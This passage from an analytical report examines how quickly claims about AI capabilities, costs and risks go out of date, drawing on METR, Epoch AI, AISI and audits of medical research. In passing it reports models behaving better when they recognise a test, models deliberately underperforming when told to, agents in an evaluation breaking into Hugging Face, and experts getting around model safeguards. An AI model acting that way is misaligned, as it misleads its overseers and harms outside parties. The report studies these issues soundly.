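METR also skips some models. In mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 led the ECI when METR last updated the page, in May. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, so the highest time horizon on the page is only a lower limit on the best available.

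Reviews of a developer's own safety assessment can take even longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and came out on 5 November, 113 days later. At 14 points a year, the ECI record would rise by more than 4 points in that time. METR limited its conclusion to the July models.

### Claims that AI costs too much

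A claim that AI could do a task but only at too high a price can go stale even if no model gets any better. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it halves every 99 days. If AI now costs k times what a buyer would pay, the claim that it is too expensive lasts for:

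t = 365 × ln k / ln 13 days

A task that costs twice the available budget becomes affordable in 99 days, and one that costs ten times the budget becomes affordable in about 11 months. These figures are rough, because an average over benchmarks may not fit a particular job, and wages or other costs may also matter.

The price of a given level of performance falls in jumps, much as record scores rise. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score on its index at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis had published its first results for Fable 5.1 eight days earlier.

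The cost of the best model does not follow the same curve. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% more to run than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A claim that a given level of performance is too expensive usually becomes false within months, but a claim that the best model is too expensive for a given kind of work may stay true for years, even as new models take first place.

### When a release leaves a claim standing

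Most new models don't set a record. Epoch AI lists at least 20 models released between Fable 5's launch and the middle of August 2026, and none of them beat Fable 5's score, so a ranking with Fable 5 in first place would still have had the correct leader.

Even when a new model sets a record, a ceiling claim often remains true. A claim that would still hold if the time horizon tripled would hold through a gain of about 8 ECI points, or nearly four typical records.

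Some claims have remained true through every new record so far. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the ECI. Everyday users may also notice little change. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the new model is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage appears on hard, long or complex tasks.

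A release can also make a claim stale without setting a record. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, scored about 5 points below Fable 5 when it came out in July 2026, but 6.8 points above Kimi K2.7 Code, which Moonshot had released five weeks earlier. The release didn't affect claims about the best AI, but anyone who had described the limits of Moonshot's models in June needed to test those limits again.

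## How old is the evidence when it is published?

By the time a study of an AI model appears, its readers can often use a better model. Three audits from 2026 measured how outdated such studies were. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the tested models with the best ones available on the day of the test. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between a model's last update and the publication of the medical study that tested it. Iacono measured model age in days.

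| Audit | Studies covered | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 18,574 papers from several fields, January 2022 to April 2026 | ECI points between the best model tested and the best public model on the test date | Median of 10.45 points |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 11,628 medical records, January 2023 to June 2026 | Quarters between the latest release of the newest model family named and publication | Mean up from 1.33 to 6.08 quarters |
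| Iacono | 40 studies chosen for variety, July 2025 to July 2026 | Days between the newest tested model's release and publication | Median of 281 days |

An ECI gap measured on the test date excludes the months of writing and peer review that follow, which the other two measures include.

### How far behind were the tested models?

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, for papers that tested a named language model on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. The search returned 112,303 records. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap language model, to screen the titles and abstracts and pick out the 18,574 papers that met the criteria. They then subtracted the ECI score of the strongest model tested in each paper from that of the best public model on the test date, which was possible for 12,668 papers.

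The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points. About one paper in six tested the best model then available.

Most of the test dates are guesses, because only 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave the date of testing. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in programming. For papers that gave no date, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap depends heavily on the assumed delay.

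| Assumed delay between test and publication | Median gap on the test date |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 90 days | 12.63 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 270 days | 7.74 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

Among the 746 scored papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, and at least a quarter had no gap. That median is close to the last row of the table, so researchers may typically run their tests about a year before publication rather than six months. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful and more likely to choose a recent model.

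The first row is the most useful for judging how old evidence is when readers first see it. It treats the publication date as the test date for nearly every paper, so it hardly depends on guesses about delay. The best model in the median paper was about 15 points behind the leading model on the day the paper came out.

Vague model names probably inflate all these figures. In 1,897 papers the main model was named only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. They could check 189 of these papers against the full text, and found that 119 used a stronger model and none used a weaker one. Leaving out every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version lowers the median gap to 7.49 points. Assuming instead that these papers used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers it to 2.21 points.

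Some choices have the opposite effect. If the pair had counted the weakest model each paper listed instead of the strongest, the median would have been 14.01 points. Their two human coders agreed on a paper's main model in only 72% of cases. This was below the standard the pair had set in advance, and they continued even though their protocol required them to stop. They also estimate that their search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two main topics it covered.

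The audit's headline figures fell between the May 2026 version and the September version. The median gap went from 10.85 to 10.45 points, its yearly widening from 5.53 to 4.07 points, and the gap for papers with a stated date from 5.01 to 3.52 points. Quoting the May figures now overstates the yearly widening by about a third.

Testing old models would matter less if authors limited their conclusions to those models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts generalise to "AI" or to language models as a class. A language model labelled the abstracts, and they corrected its labels using 231 papers that both of them had coded by hand. Using only one coder's labels for the correction would change the estimate to 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. In the hand-coded papers, the share that generalised rose from 42.4% for 2022–2024 to 59.9% for 2025–2026.

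### From ECI points to months

Record-setting models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. Dividing by that rate turns a gap into a rough number of months:

months behind = 12 × gap / 14

The median gap of 10.45 points then equals nine months, and the gap of 3.52 points for papers with a stated date equals three months. The gap of about 15 points on publication day equals nearly 13 months.

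This conversion suits only recent papers. Before September 2024 the best models gained about 6 points a year, and at that rate 10.45 points would equal 21 months. Gringras and Salahshoor put the average gain at about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, which would make 10.45 points equal to ten months. The conversion best suits the median for papers published since the start of 2025, which was 14.01 points, or 12 months.

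The result is the time the best models needed to gain that many points, which may differ from the tested model's age. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so a researcher who tested Sonnet that day would have been some months "behind" by this measure, even with a brand-new model. The median gap of nine months matches Iacono's median model age of 281 days only by coincidence, because Iacono differed in both what was measured (age) and when (at publication).

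### Is the lag growing?

Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap between the best models and the models in published tests widened by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). If the best models gained 12.5 points a year over the same period, the models in published tests improved about two-thirds as fast. Under the other assumptions about delay, the gap would have widened by 1.83 to 6.03 points a year.

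The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for 2024, then rose to 14.01 for later papers. The 2023 figure is the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the typical paper that year tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was already out. GPT-4 was the most common main model in the 2024 papers, and it was probably still close to the best at the time of testing. Then reasoning models arrived, and the best models moved further ahead of the rest. How far research falls behind therefore depends on the pace of releases as well as on researchers' habits.

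Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a similar trend in medicine. Their software searched the titles and abstracts of records in PubMed, the main index of medical research, for the names of model families such as GPT-4 or Llama. It found a family with a known release date in 5,775 records. The mean lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about 18 months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

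Some of that rise would have happened even if researchers' behavior had not changed. Once a developer stops updating a model family, the family's latest release gets one quarter older every quarter. Suppose half of all studies test a discontinued family and half test one that its developer updates every quarter. The lag grows by one quarter per quarter for the discontinued family and stays constant for the updated one, so the average lag grows by 0.5 quarters per quarter. If the average grows by only 0.2, researchers must have moved to newer families fast enough to cancel 60% of the growth.

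Bin Tareaf and colleagues made this comparison with real data. They kept each family's share of the studies at its 2023 level and let only the lag within each family change. With the mix fixed in this way, the mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The actual growth was 0.329, so the share that researchers cancelled by switching was:

1 − 0.329/0.753 = 56%

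Medical researchers are changing models at little more than half the speed needed to keep the lag constant (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%), so they are falling further behind.

The estimate covers only half of the records, because the other half name no datable model in the title or abstract, and it depends on a table of release dates that the team compiled by hand. The team also made an assumption that favors the studies, which is that each one used the latest release in its model family. If every study had used the earliest release, the lag would have grown about twice as fast, by 0.673 quarters per quarter.

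Bin Tareaf and colleagues put ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 in one discontinued family. The 2,070 records that name either have a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for records that name GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. But OpenAI kept putting new models into ChatGPT, and most of the studies that Gringras and Salahshoor could check used a newer one. If many of the studies in these records did too, part of the reported lag comes from imprecise naming. The lag still grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter among records that named a family with releases in 2024 or later.

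### Why do studies test old models?

In Iacono's sample, the newest tested model was a median of 395 days old in the 25 journal articles and 56 days old in the 14 preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. Review is the most obvious possible cause of this 11-month difference, but other differences between the two groups could matter as much, because Iacono picked the studies by hand and the journal articles were not later versions of the same preprints.

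Gringras and Salahshoor also found a larger gap in journal papers (12.63 points) than in arXiv preprints (2.91 points). But they assumed a 180-day delay for both, and authors can post a preprint within weeks of testing, so the true gap for preprints is probably larger than 2.91 points.

Even papers posted without peer review can study old models. Iacono found three preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Slow production after acceptance does not explain much of the delay either. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, but the paper's newest model was already about 287 days old.

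In May, Gringras and Salahshoor attributed about a quarter of the median gap to peer review, based on typical review times from other research. In the September version, they dropped that conclusion and wrote that such outside figures cannot settle the share. Their table shows that the share of the gap added between testing and publication depends heavily on the assumed delay. The median paper was 14.84 points behind on publication day. If testing took place 180 days earlier, the gap was 10.45 points then, and the delay added the remaining 30%. If it took place a year earlier, the gap was only 3.83 points, and the delay added 74%. Subtracting medians is crude, but no better method will narrow this range much until more authors report when they ran their tests.

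Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model instead. Their best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people to groups by chance and usually take one to two years. The models in these trials were 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies. A different statistical method reduced the difference to 1.6 quarters, and once the team allowed for the number of comparisons, this smaller difference could be due to chance.

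The team then separated model families with releases in 2024 or later (current) from those without (discontinued). Of the 58 trials that named a datable model, 62.1% had tested a discontinued family, compared with 15.6% of preprints. The other 22 trials lagged behind other studies of current families by only 0.02 quarters (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 0.55). The team argues that if slow research caused the lag, trials of current families should lag too.

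The sample of 22 trials is small, as the team acknowledges, and the measure could understate the delay. It counts a trial that tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and came out in 2025 as a test of the latest GPT-4 release before publication, which leaves out most of the two-year gap.

Slow research can also look like a poor choice of model. Researchers who began a trial with ChatGPT in early 2023 were using a current product. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' method would class that model as discontinued by the time they published, because the method uses the model family's last release date, not whether the model was current when the trial began. The finding shows that many trials report on outdated models, but not whether those models were already outdated when the trials began or became outdated before publication.

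Other evidence does suggest that researchers chose weaker models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. Even if those papers came out a full year after the tests, the tests took place in early 2025, when OpenAI had already released the much stronger o1. In 4,014 papers, researchers also used a weaker model when its developer already offered a better one of about the same age. Leaving out all papers that mention ChatGPT without a version reduces the count to 1,981.

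Cost may explain some of these choices. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the strongest reasoning models can cost 10 to 100 times as much per unit of text as weaker models from the same developer. They did not measure how much of the gap cost explains. Researchers may also keep using an older model to compare their results with earlier ones.

### Does an older model make a finding wrong?

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a finding isn't necessarily wrong because it comes from models behind the frontier. Some findings also hold for better models. For example, the formatting fault described in *LatentMD* persisted in most of the newer models.

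Gringras and Salahshoor did not find larger gaps in papers with negative conclusions about AI than in papers with positive ones, though they had expected to. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This is only weak evidence that testing outdated models doesn't make conclusions more negative, because researchers may set easier tasks for weaker models.

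How much a gap matters depends on the claim. By Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 ECI points to one doubling of the time horizon, a model 10.45 points ahead can handle tasks about four times as long. A claim about the longest task AI can manage would therefore have been wrong on the day of the test if it was based on the median paper's model. People who want a good answer to a question might notice a much smaller difference. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the median gap was 94 Elo points, which means users should prefer the stronger model's answer about 63% of the time.

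The ECI does not directly measure clinical, legal or teaching skill either. Two models ten points apart might be almost equal at reading heart traces, or much further apart than the index suggests, and only a new test on the same task can show which.

An old model may even be the right one to test. If a hospital still uses GPT-4o, a study of GPT-4o is more useful to its doctors than a study of the latest Claude model. But an abstract can mislead readers if it describes the results as being about "AI" without naming the model. Iacono cites OpenAI's own scores on SWE-bench Verified, which were 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. OpenAI changed the test set-up as well as the model, so the model doesn't account for all of the difference. Still, a reader who took 33.2% as the score for AI in general would have been badly misled within a year and a half of GPT-4o's release.

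The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the ECI gap as an error rate, but a general claim about AI still lacks support.

### How reviews add to the lag

A review summarises studies that were already out of date when they appeared, and then adds delays of its own. The age of the evidence in a review, on the day the review comes out, has three parts:

- the age of the model when the original study came out
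- the time between that study's publication and the end of the review's search
- the time between the end of the search and the review's publication

Bin Tareaf and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for medicine. In a review of every study published between January 2023 and June 2026, the average study would have come out about three quarters before the search ended, because the number of studies grew by about 27% a quarter. With steady output, it would have been six or seven quarters. When the average study appeared, the mean lag was about five quarters. If the reviewers then take two quarters to write and publish, the total is ten quarters, or two and a half years. Two quarters is quick, since medical journals typically take about 189 days from submission to publication. At 14 points a year, the best available model would gain about 35 ECI points in two and a half years.

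The newest model named in a review was 3.5 quarters older than the newest named in other empirical studies published at the same time. Of the reviews that named a datable model, 64.8% named only discontinued model families. These figures may understate the lag, because the newest model in a review is newer than the typical model in it. Only 27% of reviews name a datable model in the title or abstract, so the lag in the rest could be larger or smaller.

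A large review can miss whole generations of models. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a 2026 review by Chen and colleagues that covers 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine. Its search ended in September 2025, so it could not include any studies of Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, which both came out later that year.

The audits of lag have the same problem. The papers and ECI scores in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit stop in April 2026. By December the best models had probably gained about nine more ECI points, putting the audited papers that much further behind.

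Medical reviewers usually give the most weight to randomised trials, because random assignment protects against many kinds of bias. In this field, that also gives the most weight to evidence about some of the oldest models. Excluding studies of discontinued model families could make the conclusions more current, but it would remove 36 of the 58 trials that name a datable model.

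## Do claims about risk and real-world use age as fast as test scores?

A claim about what AI can do is usually only one part of a claim about risk. Whether AI helps criminals break into hospital computers, for example, also depends on who can use the most capable models, how well the models' safeguards work, and how well hospitals protect themselves. The parts of a risk claim go out of date at different speeds and for different reasons.

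| Part of the claim | Example | What can make it stale |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No current model can break into a well-defended network alone | A stronger model, or better tools for an existing one |
| Access | Only a few companies control models this capable | A comparable model that anyone can download |
| Safeguards | The model refuses dangerous requests | A new way around the refusals |
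| Exposure | Few people let AI agents handle their money | Wider use of AI, even if no model improves |

Exposure is the easiest part to overlook. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also looks at how people use AI. It found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that people were increasingly trusting AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. An assessment that assumed such uses were rare would have gone out of date even if the technology had not improved.

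How long the whole claim lasts depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose that "the model can't do it" has a half-life of six months and "the safeguards would stop it" has a half-life of 12 months, that both hazards are constant, and that the two fail independently. If the argument for safety needs both to be true, the hazards add up and its half-life is 1/(1/6 + 1/12) = 4 months. If either one is enough, the share of such arguments still standing after t months is:

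1 − (1 − 2^(−t/6)) × (1 − 2^(−t/12))

This falls to half after nearly 16 months. An argument with a backup lasts about four times as long as one that needs both parts. But assuming independence is generous, because a single event can remove several protections. For example, when a developer lets people download a model, more people can use it, and they can also remove its safeguards.

### When safety tests stop ruling things out

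Developers have often argued that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous. To check, they give it a test that is easier than the dangerous task. If the model fails, it presumably couldn't do the real task either. Once models routinely pass the test, developers can no longer use it to argue that those models are safe, even though the real task may still be too hard for them.

In 2025, three AI companies' case for releasing new models came to depend more on safeguards and less on the models being unable to help create biological weapons. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra precautions because it could not rule out that they would help someone create such weapons. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. None of the companies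 had proved that its model was dangerous.

Anthropic's tests of AI research and development (R&D) were also all close to saturation by November 2025, according to a post by Hjalmar Wijk quoted in *wunan's shortform*. Wijk was citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card is the document on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. Wijk saw very little evidence in it against a dramatic acceleration of AI research in the near future.

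Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out the next danger level in its safety policy. In February 2026 the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

A staff survey has no maximum score, and the people answering know the job. It is also much quicker than building a new test. But outsiders can't repeat it, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. The question's meaning may also change, because what counts as "entry-level work" will shift as researchers hand more of their tasks to AI.

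METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied substantially on non-public material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. By September, METR's own assessments depended heavily on such material. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, for which it had ten working days of access.

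Three weeks later, METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that included five test tasks. METR tried to determine whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. A benchmark score can't settle either question, because both are about how fast work gets done at a company.

Such conclusions can be out of date by the time they appear. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain about this. It reached that conclusion on 23 September and published it 47 days later, on 9 November. On 5 November, METR had published its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information. METR directed readers to that assessment because anyone going by publication dates would have mistaken the older conclusion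 for the newer one.

Estimates of the acceleration also changed during the autumn. Mowshowitz notes that the Opus 5.5 system card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR's assessment put it at roughly two. The earlier estimate is still consistent with the later one because it gave only a lower limit. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra's personal reading of METR's assessment, which was that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

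A safety test can also become less informative while its scores stay the same. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that models can and do choose to behave better when they know someone is testing them. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence when the model recognises the test.

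### Hacking and the eight-month estimate

AISI applied METR's time-horizon method to cybersecurity tasks, using experts' estimates of how long each would take a person. At the start of 2023, models had a 50% chance of success only on tasks of under ten minutes, but by the middle of 2025 they had the same chance on tasks of more than an hour. AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete half the time doubled roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time may well be shorter.

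An upper bound on the doubling time also limits how long a ceiling claim can last if the trend continues. Suppose the time horizon for hacking was one hour in mid-2025 and somebody claimed that no model had reached eight hours. Eight hours is three doublings away, so at no more than eight months per doubling, the claim would last at most 24 months. At METR's 131 days per doubling for software, it would last only 13 months. A reader who treated the upper bound as the best estimate could wait nearly a year too long before checking the claim again.

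AISI's data only include models released up to October 2025, so the estimate doesn't cover the models that took the lead in 2026. Reassuring claims went out of date even within that period. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, but by the time of the report they completed half. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

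Some of the tests have also since become too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI points out that this is the highest possible score, so it doesn't show the limit of what the model can do.

A ceiling claim can also fail without a new model. AISI compared models that had only basic tools with agents that used the best software from outside developers. On SWE-bench, this software raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. Historically, even the strongest new model with basic tools did not match the previous generation's best agent. More recent tests showed signs that the difference was shrinking, but AISI could not tell whether this would last. A developer's finding that a model is harmless with basic tools may not hold once others build better tools for it.

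Events outside any benchmark can make claims about how models behave out of date. AISI reported that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to do so or to copy themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident would have refuted a broader claim that agents under test had never attacked an outside company, but it did not refute AISI's statement, which was about other kinds of behaviour. OpenAI later based a new evaluation on the incident.

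### Safeguards and the spread of open models

Alarming claims go out of date too. AISI compared the expert effort needed to get around the safeguards of two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the more resistant model took 40 times as much effort, so if the other had taken ten minutes, it would have taken nearly seven hours. A claim that an expert can defeat any model's safeguards within minutes could therefore have gone out of date within half a year.

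A 40-fold increase in six months is equivalent to a doubling every 34 days, far faster than any of the capability trends, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The comparison also covered only some kinds of request, and AISI found that safeguards varied between models. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so the claim that every system has weaknesses was still true even when those in the best-protected models were no longer easy to find.

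Strong safeguards can also make capability hard to measure. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes tests of a recent Claude model by the biology software company LatchBio. The main pattern across 10,552 runs was frequent refusal. On one benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. When it did answer, LatchBio saw better reasoning than in Claude Opus 5, but the small number of answers made a numerical comparison difficult. A low score in such a test could rise overnight if Anthropic relaxed the safeguards.

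A company's safeguards on its own service don't control the models that people can download elsewhere. AISI cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also holds for a dangerous capability, the claim that the capability is available only behind safeguards will usually stay true for four to eight months after a closed model first acquires it. Defenders can use that time to prepare, but the safeguards can't prevent misuse permanently. The gap was narrowing when AISI reported it, so defenders may now have less time.

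### Does AI make programmers faster?

METR's work on programmers is the clearest case of a claim about real-world use that went out of date. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

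The result described early-2025 models, but many people took it to mean that AI slows programmers down in general. That broader claim had weak support from the start. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of repeated trials in medicine and economics. The 95% interval runs from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The estimated probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%, so there was a substantial chance that AI was already speeding programmers up on average.

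In February 2026, about seven months after publishing the trial, METR released an update based on a follow-up study. It concluded that newer models probably do speed developers up. It also found that its method had become unreliable, because some developers now refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds from the study three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the remaining seven take 12 hours with AI instead of 14, and the measured saving is only 14%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the speed-up in its raw data.

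METR (2026) lists other changes that made the two studies hard to compare. Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from working without AI, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for their reluctance. The later study probably also missed the most active AI users. Some developers said they now chose different tasks to suit AI agents' strengths.

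Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made the time per task ambiguous. If a developer completes three one-hour tasks side by side in 90 minutes, each appears to take 50% longer, even though the developer's output per hour has doubled. AI had changed how people worked, so a study design that made sense in early 2025 no longer measured what METR wanted to know.

METR then tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) asked separately about value and speed, because doing a task faster is useful only if the task is worth doing. For example, someone might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would otherwise have taken two hours. That is a 12-fold speed-up, but the chart may be worth very little if nobody would have made it without AI.

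METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. One is that developers in its first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. The survey shows that people thought AI was helping them in early 2026, but it doesn't show how much AI helped.

In November 2026 METR tried a design that avoids some of these problems. The pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. All had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

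Nobody had to give up AI, so people who rely on it had less reason to refuse. Because the task was fixed, participants could not choose work that suited their model. But the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and progress on it may not carry over to the rest of a researcher's work.

The two models came out about four months apart, so if the result holds more widely, a measurement of how much AI helps researchers could be badly out of date within that time. The pilot appeared 174 days after Fable 5's release, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by then.

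### Novices in a biology laboratory

A biology trial tested a claim about risk more directly than a benchmark can. Researchers randomly assigned novices to do a series of laboratory tasks using either mid-2025 language models and the internet or the internet alone. The results, published in February 2026, showed no significant difference in how many people completed the whole series.

This was reassuring about those models and novices, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help, because a trial can miss a modest effect. AISI had found a clear advantage in planning, an earlier stage of such work. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The findings are compatible, since someone can have a good plan but lack the practical skill to carry it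 out.

The two parts of this explanation will probably age differently. Better models can improve a plan as soon as they come out, but a person's skill with equipment improves only with practice. This is a reason to expect the trial's result to last longer than a benchmark score from the same date. But the result may not hold for the models of December 2026, which may be much better at guiding a beginner through each step and spotting mistakes.

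Randomised trials like this are hard to repeat for every new model. Luca Righetti, who helped run one, wrote a note for METR about their role in AI safety testing. The biology trial took months, and several new leading models can come out in that time. A developer deciding whether to release a model next week can't wait for a new trial, so it has to judge how far the old result still applies.

### Is AI's weakness in judgement lasting?

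The best case that these claims age more slowly than test scores comes from work whose quality is hard to check. On the Epoch AI tasks, for example, all six of Hong's models fell short of the standard for an employee. METR also found weaknesses in models' judgement in its November 2026 tests. According to Newsroom America, models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

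OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. METR had found in a March 2026 note that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR added that more elicitation or human feedback might help, so part of the shortfall may have come from how people used the models.

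The finding at Epoch AI is too recent to show how long such limits last. One of the models, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November, so by early December the claim about it had stood for less than a month. In survival analysis it would count as a censored case, like the claims that still stood at the end of the ten-claim example. A single pass mark can also hide progress. A model that improved from doing a fifth of a job acceptably to doing four-fifths would fail both times, and the claim that no model meets the standard would look equally secure until a model passed.

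METR's evaluation-design tasks give a better idea of the direction. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" on these tasks, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, though a design could be competent without being worth using. The claim that AI is far from being able to design evaluations lasted no more than a year. The claim that AI can't design a useful one still stands, but the improved ratings suggest that it may not last much longer.

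Claims about judgement may also seem durable because people check them less often. A computer can rerun a programming benchmark on the day a model comes out, whereas METR's researchers had to score each evaluation design themselves. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

A claim that compares kinds of work is more likely to last than one that sets a fixed limit on what AI can do. "AI is better at programming than at judgement" can remain true while AI improves at both, as long as the gap persists. It may persist because developers have no automatic check they can use to train a model to choose good research questions. Naam's finding that time horizons in everyday work have grown more slowly than those METR measures also suggests that the gap is not closing quickly, though the finding covers only four months.

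Claims based on real-world use can also go out of date quickly. METR's randomised trial of developers doing their own work found that AI slowed them down, but within seven months its successor suggested the opposite. The findings about judgement have not yet seen a comparable reversal, but they are only a few weeks old.

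## How often should an assessment be updated?

The *International AI Safety Report*, an overview of AI capabilities and risks backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, first came out in January 2025. The first of its Key Updates, shorter reports on the areas that had changed most, followed in October. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explained in its foreword that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace".

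How often to update an assessment depends on how fast the subject changes, how long publication takes and how much error readers can accept. One rule is to publish a new edition before the error exceeds what readers can accept. Another is to weigh the effort of updating against the harm done by old evidence. When progress speeds up, the first rule shortens the interval between editions much more than the second.

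### The tolerance rule

Suppose an assessment includes evidence up to a certain date (the evidence cutoff) and is published L months later (the publication lag). The next edition comes out U months after that (the update interval). Just before it appears, readers are relying on evidence that is L + U months old. If the measured quantity doubles every T months, its true value by then is 2^((L + U)/T) times the published one.

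The tolerance, m, is the largest such multiple that readers can accept. The interval must therefore satisfy 2^((L + U)/T) ≤ m, which gives:

U ≤ T × log₂(m) − L

This is the expiry formula for a ceiling claim, minus the publication lag. For example, a fourfold tolerance means readers can accept a published time horizon of 10 hours when the true one is 40. A fourfold increase is two doublings, which take 14 months at the original doubling time of seven months. Subtracting a two-month publication lag leaves 12 months between editions.

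The table gives the longest interval, in months, for METR's original doubling time, its January 2026 estimate for models since 2023 (131 days, or 4.3 months), and the 3.6 months reported in November 2026.

| Tolerance | Publication lag | T = 7 months | T = 4.3 months | T = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 months | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
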